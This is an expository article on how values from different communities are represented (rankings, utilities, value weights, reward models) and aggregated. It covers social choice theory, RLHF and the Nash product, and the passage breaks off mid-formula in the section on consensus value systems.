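# How the Numerical Representation of Conflicting Values Shapes Their Aggregation Across Communities

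## Values, value systems and the problem of combining them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, but people often disagree about what they value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of users in two communities who each tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One community prefers an answer that affirms the user's faith, while the other prefers a secular answer, such as a reminder that healing takes time. A developer with one assistant can pick a side, write something in between, or have the assistant answer differently in each community. In every case, the developer needs some record of what each community wants, and the form of that record greatly affects how those preferences can be combined.

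A *community* here means any group whose members' values are described together, whether a country, a culture, or a cluster that an analyst finds in data. The developer's problem involves three tasks.

- *Representation* means writing down each community's values in a definite form, such as a ranking, a list of numbers or a page of text.
- *Aggregation* means combining several such records. An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes several value systems and returns one value system, a choice, or a set of value systems. If it returns a single value system for a group, that is the group's *consensus value system*, a technical name which does not imply that the members agree with it.
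- *Interpolation* means constructing something that lies between two given records, for example an assistant a third of the way from the secular community to the religious one.

How the developer represents values limits how they can be combined. Suppose the developer records only that one community ranks the faith answer above the secular one and that the other community does the reverse. The record doesn't show whether the religious community would find a secular answer slightly flat or deeply hurtful, so no aggregation rule that works from it can favour the side with more at stake. A score from 0 to 10 for each answer would carry that information, but using it requires assuming that a 7 from one community means the same as a 7 from the other. This assumption, that one party's gain or loss can be measured against another's, is called *interpersonal comparability*. Representation also limits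 interpolation. The only position between two opposite orderings of two answers is a tie, while scores of 2 and 8 have a continuous range between them. If the developer pools everybody's choices into one score at the start, there are no longer two positions to interpolate between.

Developers usually learn what people want by showing them a few model-generated answers and asking which is best. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the model hardly ever produces the faith answer, nobody gets the chance to choose it, and the data won't show the disagreement.

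Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual views into collective decisions, supplies most of the aggregation rules in this field. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cautions that social choice procedures seem unable to settle the deeper questions of standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation itself.

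### Values, preferences and value systems

Researchers use "value" loosely. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and report that the majority never define the term and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, collect definitions from several decades of social psychology and keep what most of them share, namely that values are abstract concepts that guide behaviour by marking which actions or outcomes are desirable for an individual or a group. One of these definitions, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, adds that a value holds across situations and that people order their values by relative importance.

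A *preference over outcomes* is much narrower. "This person would rather read answer A than answer B" is a preference, and it could come from quite different values, such as religious conviction or respect for a grieving relative's religion. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to preference data in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether ambition or social pressure drives the choice. When two groups disagree about free speech, preference data show that one ranks it above content moderation and the other below, but leave out the reasons they might have argued over.

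There is, however, a practical case for using comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling out what makes it acceptable. Comparisons rely on the easier of these two tasks.

A *value system* is a set of values together with the priorities a person or community gives them and, in richer models, what each value implies for particular actions. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, write it as four parts:

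- a set of values, V;
- a set of alternatives, A, the things one might do;
- a table of *interpretations*, X, which scores each alternative under each value;
- a list of *value weights*, Ω, positive numbers that sum to one and say how much each value counts.

In their example, a group of friends chooses between a private car and car sharing. Each friend scores both options from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) on power, tradition and safety. One friend gives the private car 6 for power, since sharing takes away control over where to go. He gives it 3 for tradition, because he is used to carpooling, and 3 for safety, because he thinks he drives badly. He gives car sharing 2, 5 and 5. He weights the three values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

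Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the private car 3.6 and car sharing 4.4, so he should share. If he keeps his interpretations but uses another friend's weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the totals become 4.2 and 3.8, and he should drive. He should also drive if he keeps his own weights but uses that friend's interpretations, under which the private car scores 7 on everything and car sharing scores 1. Changing either the weights or the interpretations alone can reverse the decision, which is why they are recorded separately.

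Two communities that would both tick "fairness" on a questionnaire can interpret it differently, just as two friends can. Osman and d'Inverno describe a mutual-aid app whose users understand fairness to mean that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. That reading makes no sense in a community set up to help older people, who mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. There, fairness means splitting the work evenly among the volunteers.

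Some papers call an interpretation a *grounding*, while Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, call it a *judgement function*. They give each value two such functions, both ranging from −1 to 1. One scores how good it is to perform an action in a given context, and the other scores how good it is to refrain. Under benevolence, for example, helping at the scene of an accident scores 1 and not helping scores −1. They record priorities only as an order of preference, whereas Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) reports that researchers model value systems both ways, quantitatively with weights and qualitatively with order relations.

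### The three steps of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the process of deriving a shared value system from human behaviour into three steps, and later work has largely kept this division.

*Identification* is the task of determining which values are relevant to a decision. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that security is relevant to traffic planning but tradition isn't. Psychologists have published general lists of human values, but Liscio and colleagues consider them too generic for most applications.

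*Estimation* means working out how each person prioritises those values. Questionnaires are the traditional tool, but the answers are often hypothetical and may not match what people do. Actions are better evidence but leave the motive implicit, so Liscio and colleagues want to combine them with the justifications people give. Priorities also depend on context, so someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the two in a pandemic.

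*Aggregation* combines individual value systems into one for the society, for instance by finding the value system with the smallest total distance from everyone's own.

The place of interpretations in this scheme is less clear. Liscio and colleagues describe estimation mainly in terms of priorities, while Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also include the subjective meaning each person attaches to a value. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), value inference does not cover the separate problem of learning from human examples how well a decision accords with a value.

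The choice of values at the identification step also affects the kind of disagreement that reaches the aggregation step. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security in the debate about guns. Many people associate security with gun control, others with being able to defend themselves with a gun. If the analyst lists "security" as one value, the two camps may give it equal weight but interpret it in opposite ways, and an average of their interpretations may be one that nobody holds. If the analyst instead lists "personal security" and "public security" as two values, the disagreement becomes a difference in priorities, which a rule for combining priorities can at least handle.

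A result late in the chain can also reveal an error in an earlier step. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from that of her society. The list of values may have missed something she cares about, or the system may have misread her behaviour. She may also dispute that she differs from her society at all, in which case the analyst returns to the aggregation.

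### Order, size and two ideas from voting

*Ordinal* information gives only the order of options, while *cardinal* information also gives the size of the differences between them. If one person scores three answers 3, 2 and 1 and another scores them 100, 2 and 1, the two sets of scores contain the same ordinal information but very different cardinal information.

How much of this a person's values really contain is a philosophical question. According to Smart and colleagues, strong value monists hold that a single value, such as pleasure, explains all the others and comes in units with constant intervals. That would make values cardinal by nature. Pluralists hold that several things are good in themselves. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value system as an order, so many different numerical functions can represent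 the same value system. The paper warns against reading too much into any one of these functions. For example, whether the formula 2x + y makes the first value count double depends on the units of x and y.

When the information is purely ordinal, majority vote is the obvious rule, but it can fail to give an answer. For example, three communities might each rank three replies to the grieving user: one faith-based, one secular and one mixing the two.

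- The first community ranks faith above mixed above secular.
- The second ranks mixed above secular above faith.
- The third finds the mixture insincere and ranks secular above faith above mixed.

Two of the three communities prefer faith to mixed, two prefer mixed to secular, and two prefer secular to faith. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, a pattern in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Whichever reply the developer picks, a majority would prefer another one. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns the wider difficulty of combining individual rankings into a collective one.

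The *Borda count* gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points from all voters, instead of using pairwise majorities. In the cycle above, every reply gets 3 points, so they tie. With other voters, the Borda count can overrule a majority. If three people rank faith above mixed above secular, and two rank mixed above secular above faith, then faith beats each of the other replies by three votes to two. But the mixed reply, which nobody ranks last, wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

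Voting theory doesn't apply directly to value systems. Abia Alonso and colleagues observe that it treats options as atomic, while each value in a value system carries judgements about many actions, and an aggregation rule must also account for those judgements.

### How human comparisons train a language model

Language models, insofar as they have values, get most of them in a different way, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and has had some further training on example answers. This model is a *policy*, which means that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. People then compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.

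From many such choices the developers fit a *reward model*, a learned function r that gives each response a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a given prompt, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y' is

P(y preferred to y') = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y'))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change them. Each recorded choice carries a penalty of log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training fits the reward function by minimizing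 the total penalty.

The last stage adjusts the policy to earn more reward without straying too far from where it started. As Halpern and colleagues write it, the new policy π maximises

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy π_base. The number β sets how hard training pushes: when it is large, even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability from one response to another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves.

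The formula has no term for who made a choice. If three quarters of all choices favour the faith answer, the fitted gap is about 1.1, whether every person chooses faith three times in four or three quarters of the people always choose it and the rest never do. The standard reading treats the minority's choices as noise around a shared judgement. When people actually disagree, fitting the reward aggregates their judgements. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe training losses in general as implicit aggregation rules.

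### The forms a record can take

People can express the same views in several forms. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank several responses to each prompt, and to propose and rate written criteria for what a good response should do or avoid.

Researchers also convert one form into another. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large international survey of values and keeps the 41 of 59 question groups that concern what people ought to do, leaving out those about how the world is or about personal habits. For each respondent and each group, a language model writes five short scenarios, each with a response that fits the person's answers and one that contrasts with them. A respondent's ratings of the importance of family, work and leisure thus become pairs of preferred and rejected responses that DPO can use. The pairs do not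 include the ratings themselves, though the wording may still hint at them.

The table lists the main forms for representing values, each of which has defenders. Utility functions let a system model trade-offs, according to *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025), but they have to account for every exception and combination of values and may miss things that can't be measured. OpenAI's Model Spec uses text, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as covering both background values and explicit rules. Edelman and colleagues object that free text doesn't specify what a value is or how values are structured.

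| Form | What it records | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The order of the options or values | The size of the gaps, and the reasons |
| Utility function | The order and the size of the gaps | The reasons, and whether two parties' units match |
| Value weights with interpretations | How much each value counts, and how each action fares under it | Shifts of priority between contexts, and refusals to trade one value for another |
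| Reward model | One score per response, fitted to comparisons | Who made each comparison, and why |
| Set of value systems | Several distinct positions within a population | Differences among the people assigned to the same position |
| Partial order | Which options rank above which, and which pairs have no ranking | The size of the gaps |
| Text | Principles and reasons in ordinary words | Exact priorities when principles conflict |
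| Graph | Links between values, or between values and situations | Most of the detail within each value |

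## Rankings and utilities: what each allows an aggregation rule to do

The three communities' rankings of replies to a grieving user produced a majority cycle, and the Borda count gave a three-way tie. Both results depend only on how each community ordered the replies. Suppose each community also scores the replies from 0 to 10.

| | A (faith) | B (mixed) | C (secular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 10 | 6 | 0 |
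| Second community | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Third community | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The scores put the replies in the same order as before, but an analyst can now add them up. A wins with 19, against 16 for B and 12 for C. But if the second community had marked out of 30 instead of 10, its scores would be 0, 30 and 6. B would then win with 36, against 19 for A and 16 for C.

The tripled row could describe the same community using a different scale, or a community that cares three times as much. The numbers are the same in both cases, so an aggregation rule has to combine them without information about which case applies.

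### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's way of coping was to leave strength of preference out. He saw no sense in adding a quantity in one person's mind to a quantity in another's, so his framework admits only rankings. Within it, he asked which rules can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting some modest-looking conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form:

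- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where they place any third option.

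Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting satisfies the other four conditions but fails social ordering, because the cycle leaves these three communities without a ranking. If the developer holds the votes one after another, the winner depends on their order. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins but then loses to C. If it is between B and C, A is the final winner, and if it is between A and C, B is.

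One could ask for slightly less than a full ranking, for instance by letting A tie with B and B with C while A still ranks above C. Allan Gibbard showed that this gains very little, because under Arrow's other conditions the only rules it adds give every member of some group a veto. If all three communities held vetoes, each would block some rankings, leaving every reply tied with every other.

The Borda count satisfies social ordering but violates independence. If the first community moves B from second place to last, below C, then A goes from a tie with B to a lead of 3 points to 2, even though no community has changed how it ranks A against B.

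Violating independence isn't obviously a fault. Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election, where independence would require that voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot, have no effect on the collective ranking of Bush and Gore. Where someone ranks a third option is also weak evidence of how far apart they consider the other two, and a rule that satisfies independence can't use that evidence. But rules that violate independence tend to reward strategic voting. Under the Borda count, for example, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last. The question matters for language models because reward learning, in an idealised form that Halpern and colleagues analyse, ranks responses by their Borda scores.

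Another way out is to give up unrestricted domain. One restriction places the replies on a line from faith-based through mixed to secular, and assumes that each community has a favourite point and likes replies less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. The first two communities fit this pattern. The third, which finds the mixed reply insincere, doesn't, and rearranging the line won't help, because whichever reply is in the middle is some community's last choice. If the third community instead preferred the mixed reply to the faith-based one, the mixed reply would win. Some political theorists hope that discussion can move people towards single-peaked preferences, and there is some evidence that it sometimes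 does.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose that voters grade each option as, say, good, acceptable or poor, and that the option with the highest median grade wins. When the number of voters is odd, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. If we treat the scores in the table as grades, the medians are 9 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, and A still wins after the second community triples its numbers. But the method assumes that everyone means much the same thing by a grade. Michael Morreau showed that where people's thresholds for awarding a grade may differ greatly, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

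### What utilities add, and when

Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with utility functions, which give every option a number, and asked how much of the information in those numbers is real. He listed the changes one could make to the numbers without altering any fact about the people, much as one can convert lengths from inches to centimetres. An acceptable rule must produce the same collective ranking after any of these changes.

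The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several kinds of comparison that these changes may or may not preserve. A *level* comparison is about whether the first community is better off under A than the second is under B. A *unit* comparison is about whether the first community gains more from a switch to A than the second loses. Other comparisons use a fixed zero, such as the point where an outcome is neither good nor bad for someone.

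Under the weakest assumption, an analyst may change each community's numbers separately in any way that keeps their order. This is Arrow's setting in different notation. Of the rules surveyed in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004), only dictatorships are compatible with this assumption. Making the utilities cardinal doesn't help by itself, because Sen proved that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions if the analyst may still rescale and shift each community's utilities separately.

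Summing scores requires every community to use the same unit, but each can have its own zero. Adding 5 to all of the first community's scores raises every option's total by 5, so A still wins.

*Maximin*, which ranks an option by the utility of the community that does worst under it, requires utility levels to be comparable across communities. All three replies leave some community at 0, so they tie. If 5 is added to every utility in one community's row, C wins when the row is the first community's, A when it is the second's, and B when it is the third's.

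Applying the same increasing function to every community's scores can change which option has the largest sum, but not which option maximin favours. Suppose one option gives two communities scores of 9 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first has the larger sum, by 9 to 8. If every score is replaced with its square root, the second has the larger sum, by 4 to 3. Maximin favours the second option in both cases.

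*Leximin* refines maximin by comparing the next-worst-off when the worst-off are level. In the three-community profile the next-worst scores are 9, 6 and 2, so A wins. Once levels are comparable, A also wins under a very wide class of other rules. Every reply gives one community 10 and another 0, so the replies differ only in the remaining community's score. Any rule that ignores which community is which, and counts a gain for one with no loss to the others as an improvement, must therefore choose A. Someone who wants to help the worst-off and someone who wants the largest total can agree on A, provided they accept that a 9 from one community can be compared with a 6 from another.

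The table adds the *Nash product*, which multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. Its entries assume that the analyst rescales this fallback together with the options.

| What is comparable | Changes that leave the information the same | Sum | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's order only | Any order-preserving stretch, separate for each party | No | No | No |
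| Each party's differences, nothing between parties | Separate multiplier and separate shift | No | No | Yes |
| Levels between parties | One order-preserving stretch for everyone | No | Yes | No |
| Units between parties | One multiplier for everyone, separate shifts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Levels and units between parties | One multiplier and one shift for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Which row applies depends on what the utilities measure. Comparisons between people are hard to justify if the utilities measure pleasure, which only the person feeling it experiences directly, and easier if they measure how much people have of certain objective goods, such as health.

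### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even when utilities are comparable, one might ask why they should be added. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum utilities but gave no reason. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi tried to justify adding them by considering lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome.

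His argument relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's way of measuring utility. If someone's preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. On this measure, the first community's 6 for the mixed reply means that the community is indifferent between getting that reply for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the faith reply and a 40% chance of the secular one. The sizes of the gaps now reflect attitudes to risk. But tripling every number in the row doesn't change these indifferences, so the numbers still can't be compared between communities.

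Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises, which Greaves states in terms of what is better or worse for people:

1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. For each individual, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that individual obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

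It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the sum of everyone's expected utilities, given a suitable choice of scale for each person.

The reasoning behind the theorem starts from the third premise, which implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if they give everyone the same expected utility. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two lotteries. So is overall value, because the overall ranking also obeys the expected utility axioms. A function that averages in this way for every mixture of lotteries is a weighted sum of individual expected utilities plus a constant, and the third premise makes all the weights positive.

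The phrase "a suitable choice of scale" does not specify the weights. If the second community has weight w and the others have weight 1, A gets 19 and B gets 6 + 10w, so B wins once w exceeds 1.3. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism. Harsanyi gave a reason for adding utilities, but someone still has to choose w.

Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that nothing in the argument shows that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Suppose the first community's well-being under the three replies is the square of its utility, or 100, 36 and 0. It would accept the same gambles as before, but out of caution. The mixed reply would take it 36% of the way from the worst outcome to the best, instead of 60%. If the same held for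 everyone, Harsanyi's total would be a sum of the square roots of well-being. That sum gives extra weight to those who have least, which utilitarians never meant to recommend.

Harsanyi replied that Sen's position was disguised utilitarianism, because someone who accepts the premises would choose just as a utilitarian does and merely refuse to call the quantity welfare. Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't pick out one exact scale of differences. On her account, Harsanyi proposed such a scale and then asked whether utilitarianism is true on it, and he couldn't have confused it with an older quantity because no older one was as exact. If she is right, the dispute is about what words mean. Her argument will persuade only those who doubt that they can tell, without thinking about gambles, that one loss is twice as bad as another.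 Sen thought introspection could support such judgements.

Other replies are more technical. Mongin (1994) proved an analogue of the theorem that covers many possible sets of utilities at once, which makes it easier to compare with other characterisations of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion has utilitarian content. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think their proposal succeeds on normative grounds.

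The objection matters in practice for a developer because utilities derived from choices between gambles reflect caution as well as strength of feeling. A cautious community will give a high number to a safe middle option like B even if B benefits it little.

The premises are also open to doubt. If giving a medicine to Ann is as good overall as giving it to Bob, the first premise implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing either one, although many people find the toss fairer. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont object to the third premise because people are the final authority on their own tastes but not on the facts. For example, two communities might both favour a new policy for an assistant only because each wrongly expects it to bring the other round to its side.

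In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer ranks societies without knowing which member he will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. He would therefore maximise average utility. John Rawls used a similar device but reached maximin, because he thought people in that position shouldn't follow standard decision theory. Their disagreement about how to choose under ignorance leads to different ways of combining utilities.

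### Normalising instead of comparing

Someone who wants to add utilities but has no grounds for comparing them can first put all parties on a standard scale. *Range normalisation* sets each party's worst listed option at 0 and its best at 1. The second community's row is then the same whether it marks out of 10 or out of 30, so tripling its scores has no effect and A wins both times. *Variance normalisation* divides each party's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the average. A also wins the three-community profile under this method.

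The two methods can disagree, however. Take two parties, X and Y, and four new options.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's scores | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Y's scores | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal standard deviations | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2 | 0 |

Both parties' scores already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation does not change them and B wins narrowly. X's standard deviation is about 0.43 and Y's is 0.5. Dividing each party's scores by its standard deviation multiplies X's by about 2.35 and Y's by 2, so A wins. X gets the larger multiplier because three of its four scores lie close together near 0, while Y's are split evenly between 0 and 1.

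The same choice between methods arises in work on moral uncertainty, which is about how to act when one is unsure which ethical theory is true. There, theories take the place of communities, and they don't share a unit either. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend variance normalisation as a way of giving each theory equal influence. One argument for it is that the variance depends on all the options, while the range depends only on the best and the worst.

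The argument can be made more exact by calculating how much a party can expect to gain from having its scores counted when it knows nothing about the others. Suppose the other scores are random and the party's own influence is small. Counting its scores then changes each option's chance of winning in proportion to how far the party's score for that option lies above or below its average. Multiplying these changes by the scores and adding them up gives an expected gain proportional to the variance of its scores. When all variances are equal, every party therefore expects the same gain in the new units. With equal ranges, X has a variance of about 0.18 and Y a variance of 0.25, so Y has more influence.

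But equal influence may be the wrong aim. Normalisation gives a community that barely cares which reply the assistant gives as much weight as one that finds a reply deeply hurtful. Similarly, if two ethical theories differ only in that one treats all the stakes as twice as high, normalisation gives both the same numbers. If the stakes really do differ, this removes a difference that should affect the result.

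Daniel Hausman objects to range normalisation in particular. If one person is content with cheap food and another is satisfied only with caviar, range normalisation assigns both a utility of 1 when they get what they want. Treating them as equally well off isn't obviously fair to the person with modest tastes.

The results of both methods also depend on which options are on the list. Adding an option E that X scores at 0 and Y at −1 doubles Y's range and so halves the differences among Y's other scores, even though E would never win. Range normalisation then gives A 1.5 and B 1.05, so A wins instead of B.

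Variance normalisation is sensitive to duplicates. If E is left out and a second wording of A is added with the same scores, X's scores spread more widely, so its multiplier falls from 2.35 to 2.07, while Y's rises from 2 to 2.04. B then beats A by 2.14 to 2.07, so listing A twice has made it lose. This would be a nuisance with language models, which can produce any number of paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar sensitivity to near-duplicates in reward learning.

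One remedy is to normalise over a fixed list, such as every reply the model might give. But the analyst then has to decide how much each reply counts in the average, and that choice can change the winner, just as the choice of list did.

### The Nash product

The Nash product, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, needs neither a common scale nor normalisation. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is the utility each party gets if there is no agreement. It subtracts that amount from the party's utility for each option, multiplies the parties' gains, and selects the option with the largest product. Measuring one party's utilities in units a third of the size triples every product, so the order of the options stays the same.

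Suppose a failure to agree is worth −1 to each of the three communities, slightly worse than any reply. Their gains from the faith-based reply are then 11, 1 and 10, and the product is 110. The mixed reply gives 7 × 11 × 1 = 77, and the secular reply gives 1 × 3 × 11 = 33. A wins. If the second community triples its scale, its disagreement point becomes −3, the products become 330, 231 and 99, and A still wins. (With disagreement points of 0, every reply would leave some community with no gain, and all three products would be 0.)

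The disagreement point can decide the result, though. On the original scale, if a breakdown would be much worse for the third community, at −10 instead of −1, B wins with 770, against 209 for A and 60 for C. If only the first community's disagreement point changes to −10, C wins with 330, against 200 for A and 176 for B. If only the second's changes, A wins. In each case, the community that would suffer most from a breakdown gets the reply it likes least.

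This makes sense as a prediction about bargaining, since a party that would be badly hurt by a breakdown will settle for less. It is much less attractive as a reason for giving a vulnerable community the reply it likes least. A developer also has to decide what "no agreement" would mean for an assistant. It could mean no reply, the model as it was before training, or a separate assistant for each community.

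Sen's result on cardinal utilities without comparisons does not rule out the Nash product, because the Nash product violates independence. Its ranking of A and B can depend on a third possibility, the breakdown. In the example, A was ahead of B until the third community's disagreement point changed, even though nobody's utility for either reply had changed.

Maximizing the Nash product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Taking logarithms makes each further unit count for less when it goes to a party that already has a lot. Hervé Moulin places the usual rules on one scale of aversion to inequality, with the sum at 0, the Nash product at 1 and leximin at infinity.

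### Which compromise people choose

Philosophers often argue for one of these rules by describing a case where another rule gives a result they find wrong. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead generated many cases and asked members of the public which option was the best compromise.

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life. In one case, the first proposal saved the groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second saved them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saved each group $51. The second proposal had the largest sum (203, compared with 153 for the third), while the third had the largest product (132,651, compared with 10,201 for the second).

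In the main set of scenarios, every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the Nash product disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios. The experiment used 18 scenarios in which they disagreed and 11 in which they agreed, as a control. Each scenario appeared in four versions, and three people answered each version.

Since raw numbers are hard to take in, some participants saw charts. In the area chart, the proposal with the largest sum covered the most area, and in the volume chart, the proposal with the largest product filled the most space. Each condition had 102 participants. A random guess would match a given rule a third of the time.

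| Chart | Rules disagree: chose the Nash product's option | Rules disagree: chose the sum's option | Rules agree: chose their shared option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

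Support for the Nash product was strongest with the area chart, even though that chart displays the quantity that the sum maximises, so the charts didn't simply lead people to the matching rule. The result without charts is harder to interpret. When the rules agreed, only 42% of participants without charts chose the option that both rules favoured, which suggests that many of them were struggling with the numbers.

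Another weakness of the main set of scenarios is that they can't distinguish people who follow the Nash product from people who like equal shares or want to protect the worst-off group. With only three possible outcomes and groups of equal size, the rules can disagree in only one way, leaving ties aside. One proposal gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, and the other gives 51 to everyone. All of these people would choose 51 for everyone.

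Moore and colleagues also found the same trend in scenarios without charts, with outcomes drawn from the full range of 1 to 101. Participants preferred the Nash product's proposals to those of maximin. They also preferred the Nash product to a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, at every penalty size for which the two rules disagreed.

The participants were all adults in the United States, and people elsewhere may have different intuitions about compromise. Participants also saw outcomes in shared units such as dollars or days, measured from zero, so the experiment didn't vary the disagreement point or test the Nash product when parties have no common scale, which is where it has its main advantage.

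The researchers gave the same scenarios to several language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4, the best performer, favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set's control scenarios, it chose the option the rules agreed on more often than chance only when the prompt described the steps of the Nash product. It is therefore doubtful that the model was judging compromises as people do.

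Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets to see how often they would disagree in practice. In Value Kaleidoscope, which lists weighted values for and against an action, the rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%. In Moral Machine, which collects judgements about self-driving car accidents, they disagreed in 89 of 12,600, or about 0.7%. The rate was about 17% in the scenarios with outcomes from 1 to 101. The researchers consider all these figures rough because the number of disagreements varies dramatically with the shape of the input numbers.

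## Value weights and interpretations: building a consensus value system

The sum, maximin and the Nash product all take one number per option from each community. A value system also separately records the value weights and interpretations behind that number, meaning how much the community cares about each value and what it believes about it. A consensus value system therefore needs both group weights and group interpretations. The main published method computes these separately, which keeps the calculation simple but can lose the connection between a community's interpretation of a value and the weight it gives that value.

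### The model and the distance formula

Write ω(v) for the weight a community gives to value v, and x(a, v) for how far it thinks action a promotes that value, from −1 (strongly demotes) to 1 (strongly promotes). The x's form a matrix with a row for each action and a column for each value. The community's *verdict* on an action is the weighted sum along its row:

verdict(a) = Σ ω(v) × x(a, v)

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) gives every party its own matrix, so parties can differ in how they interpret values as well as in how they weight them.

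Their method assumes that all parties use the same list of values and the same list of actions. It then treats each party's matrix as a list of numbers, T_i, and looks for the list T that minimises the distance

D_p = ( Σ_i s_i Σ_j |T_i[j] − T[j]|^p )^(1/p)

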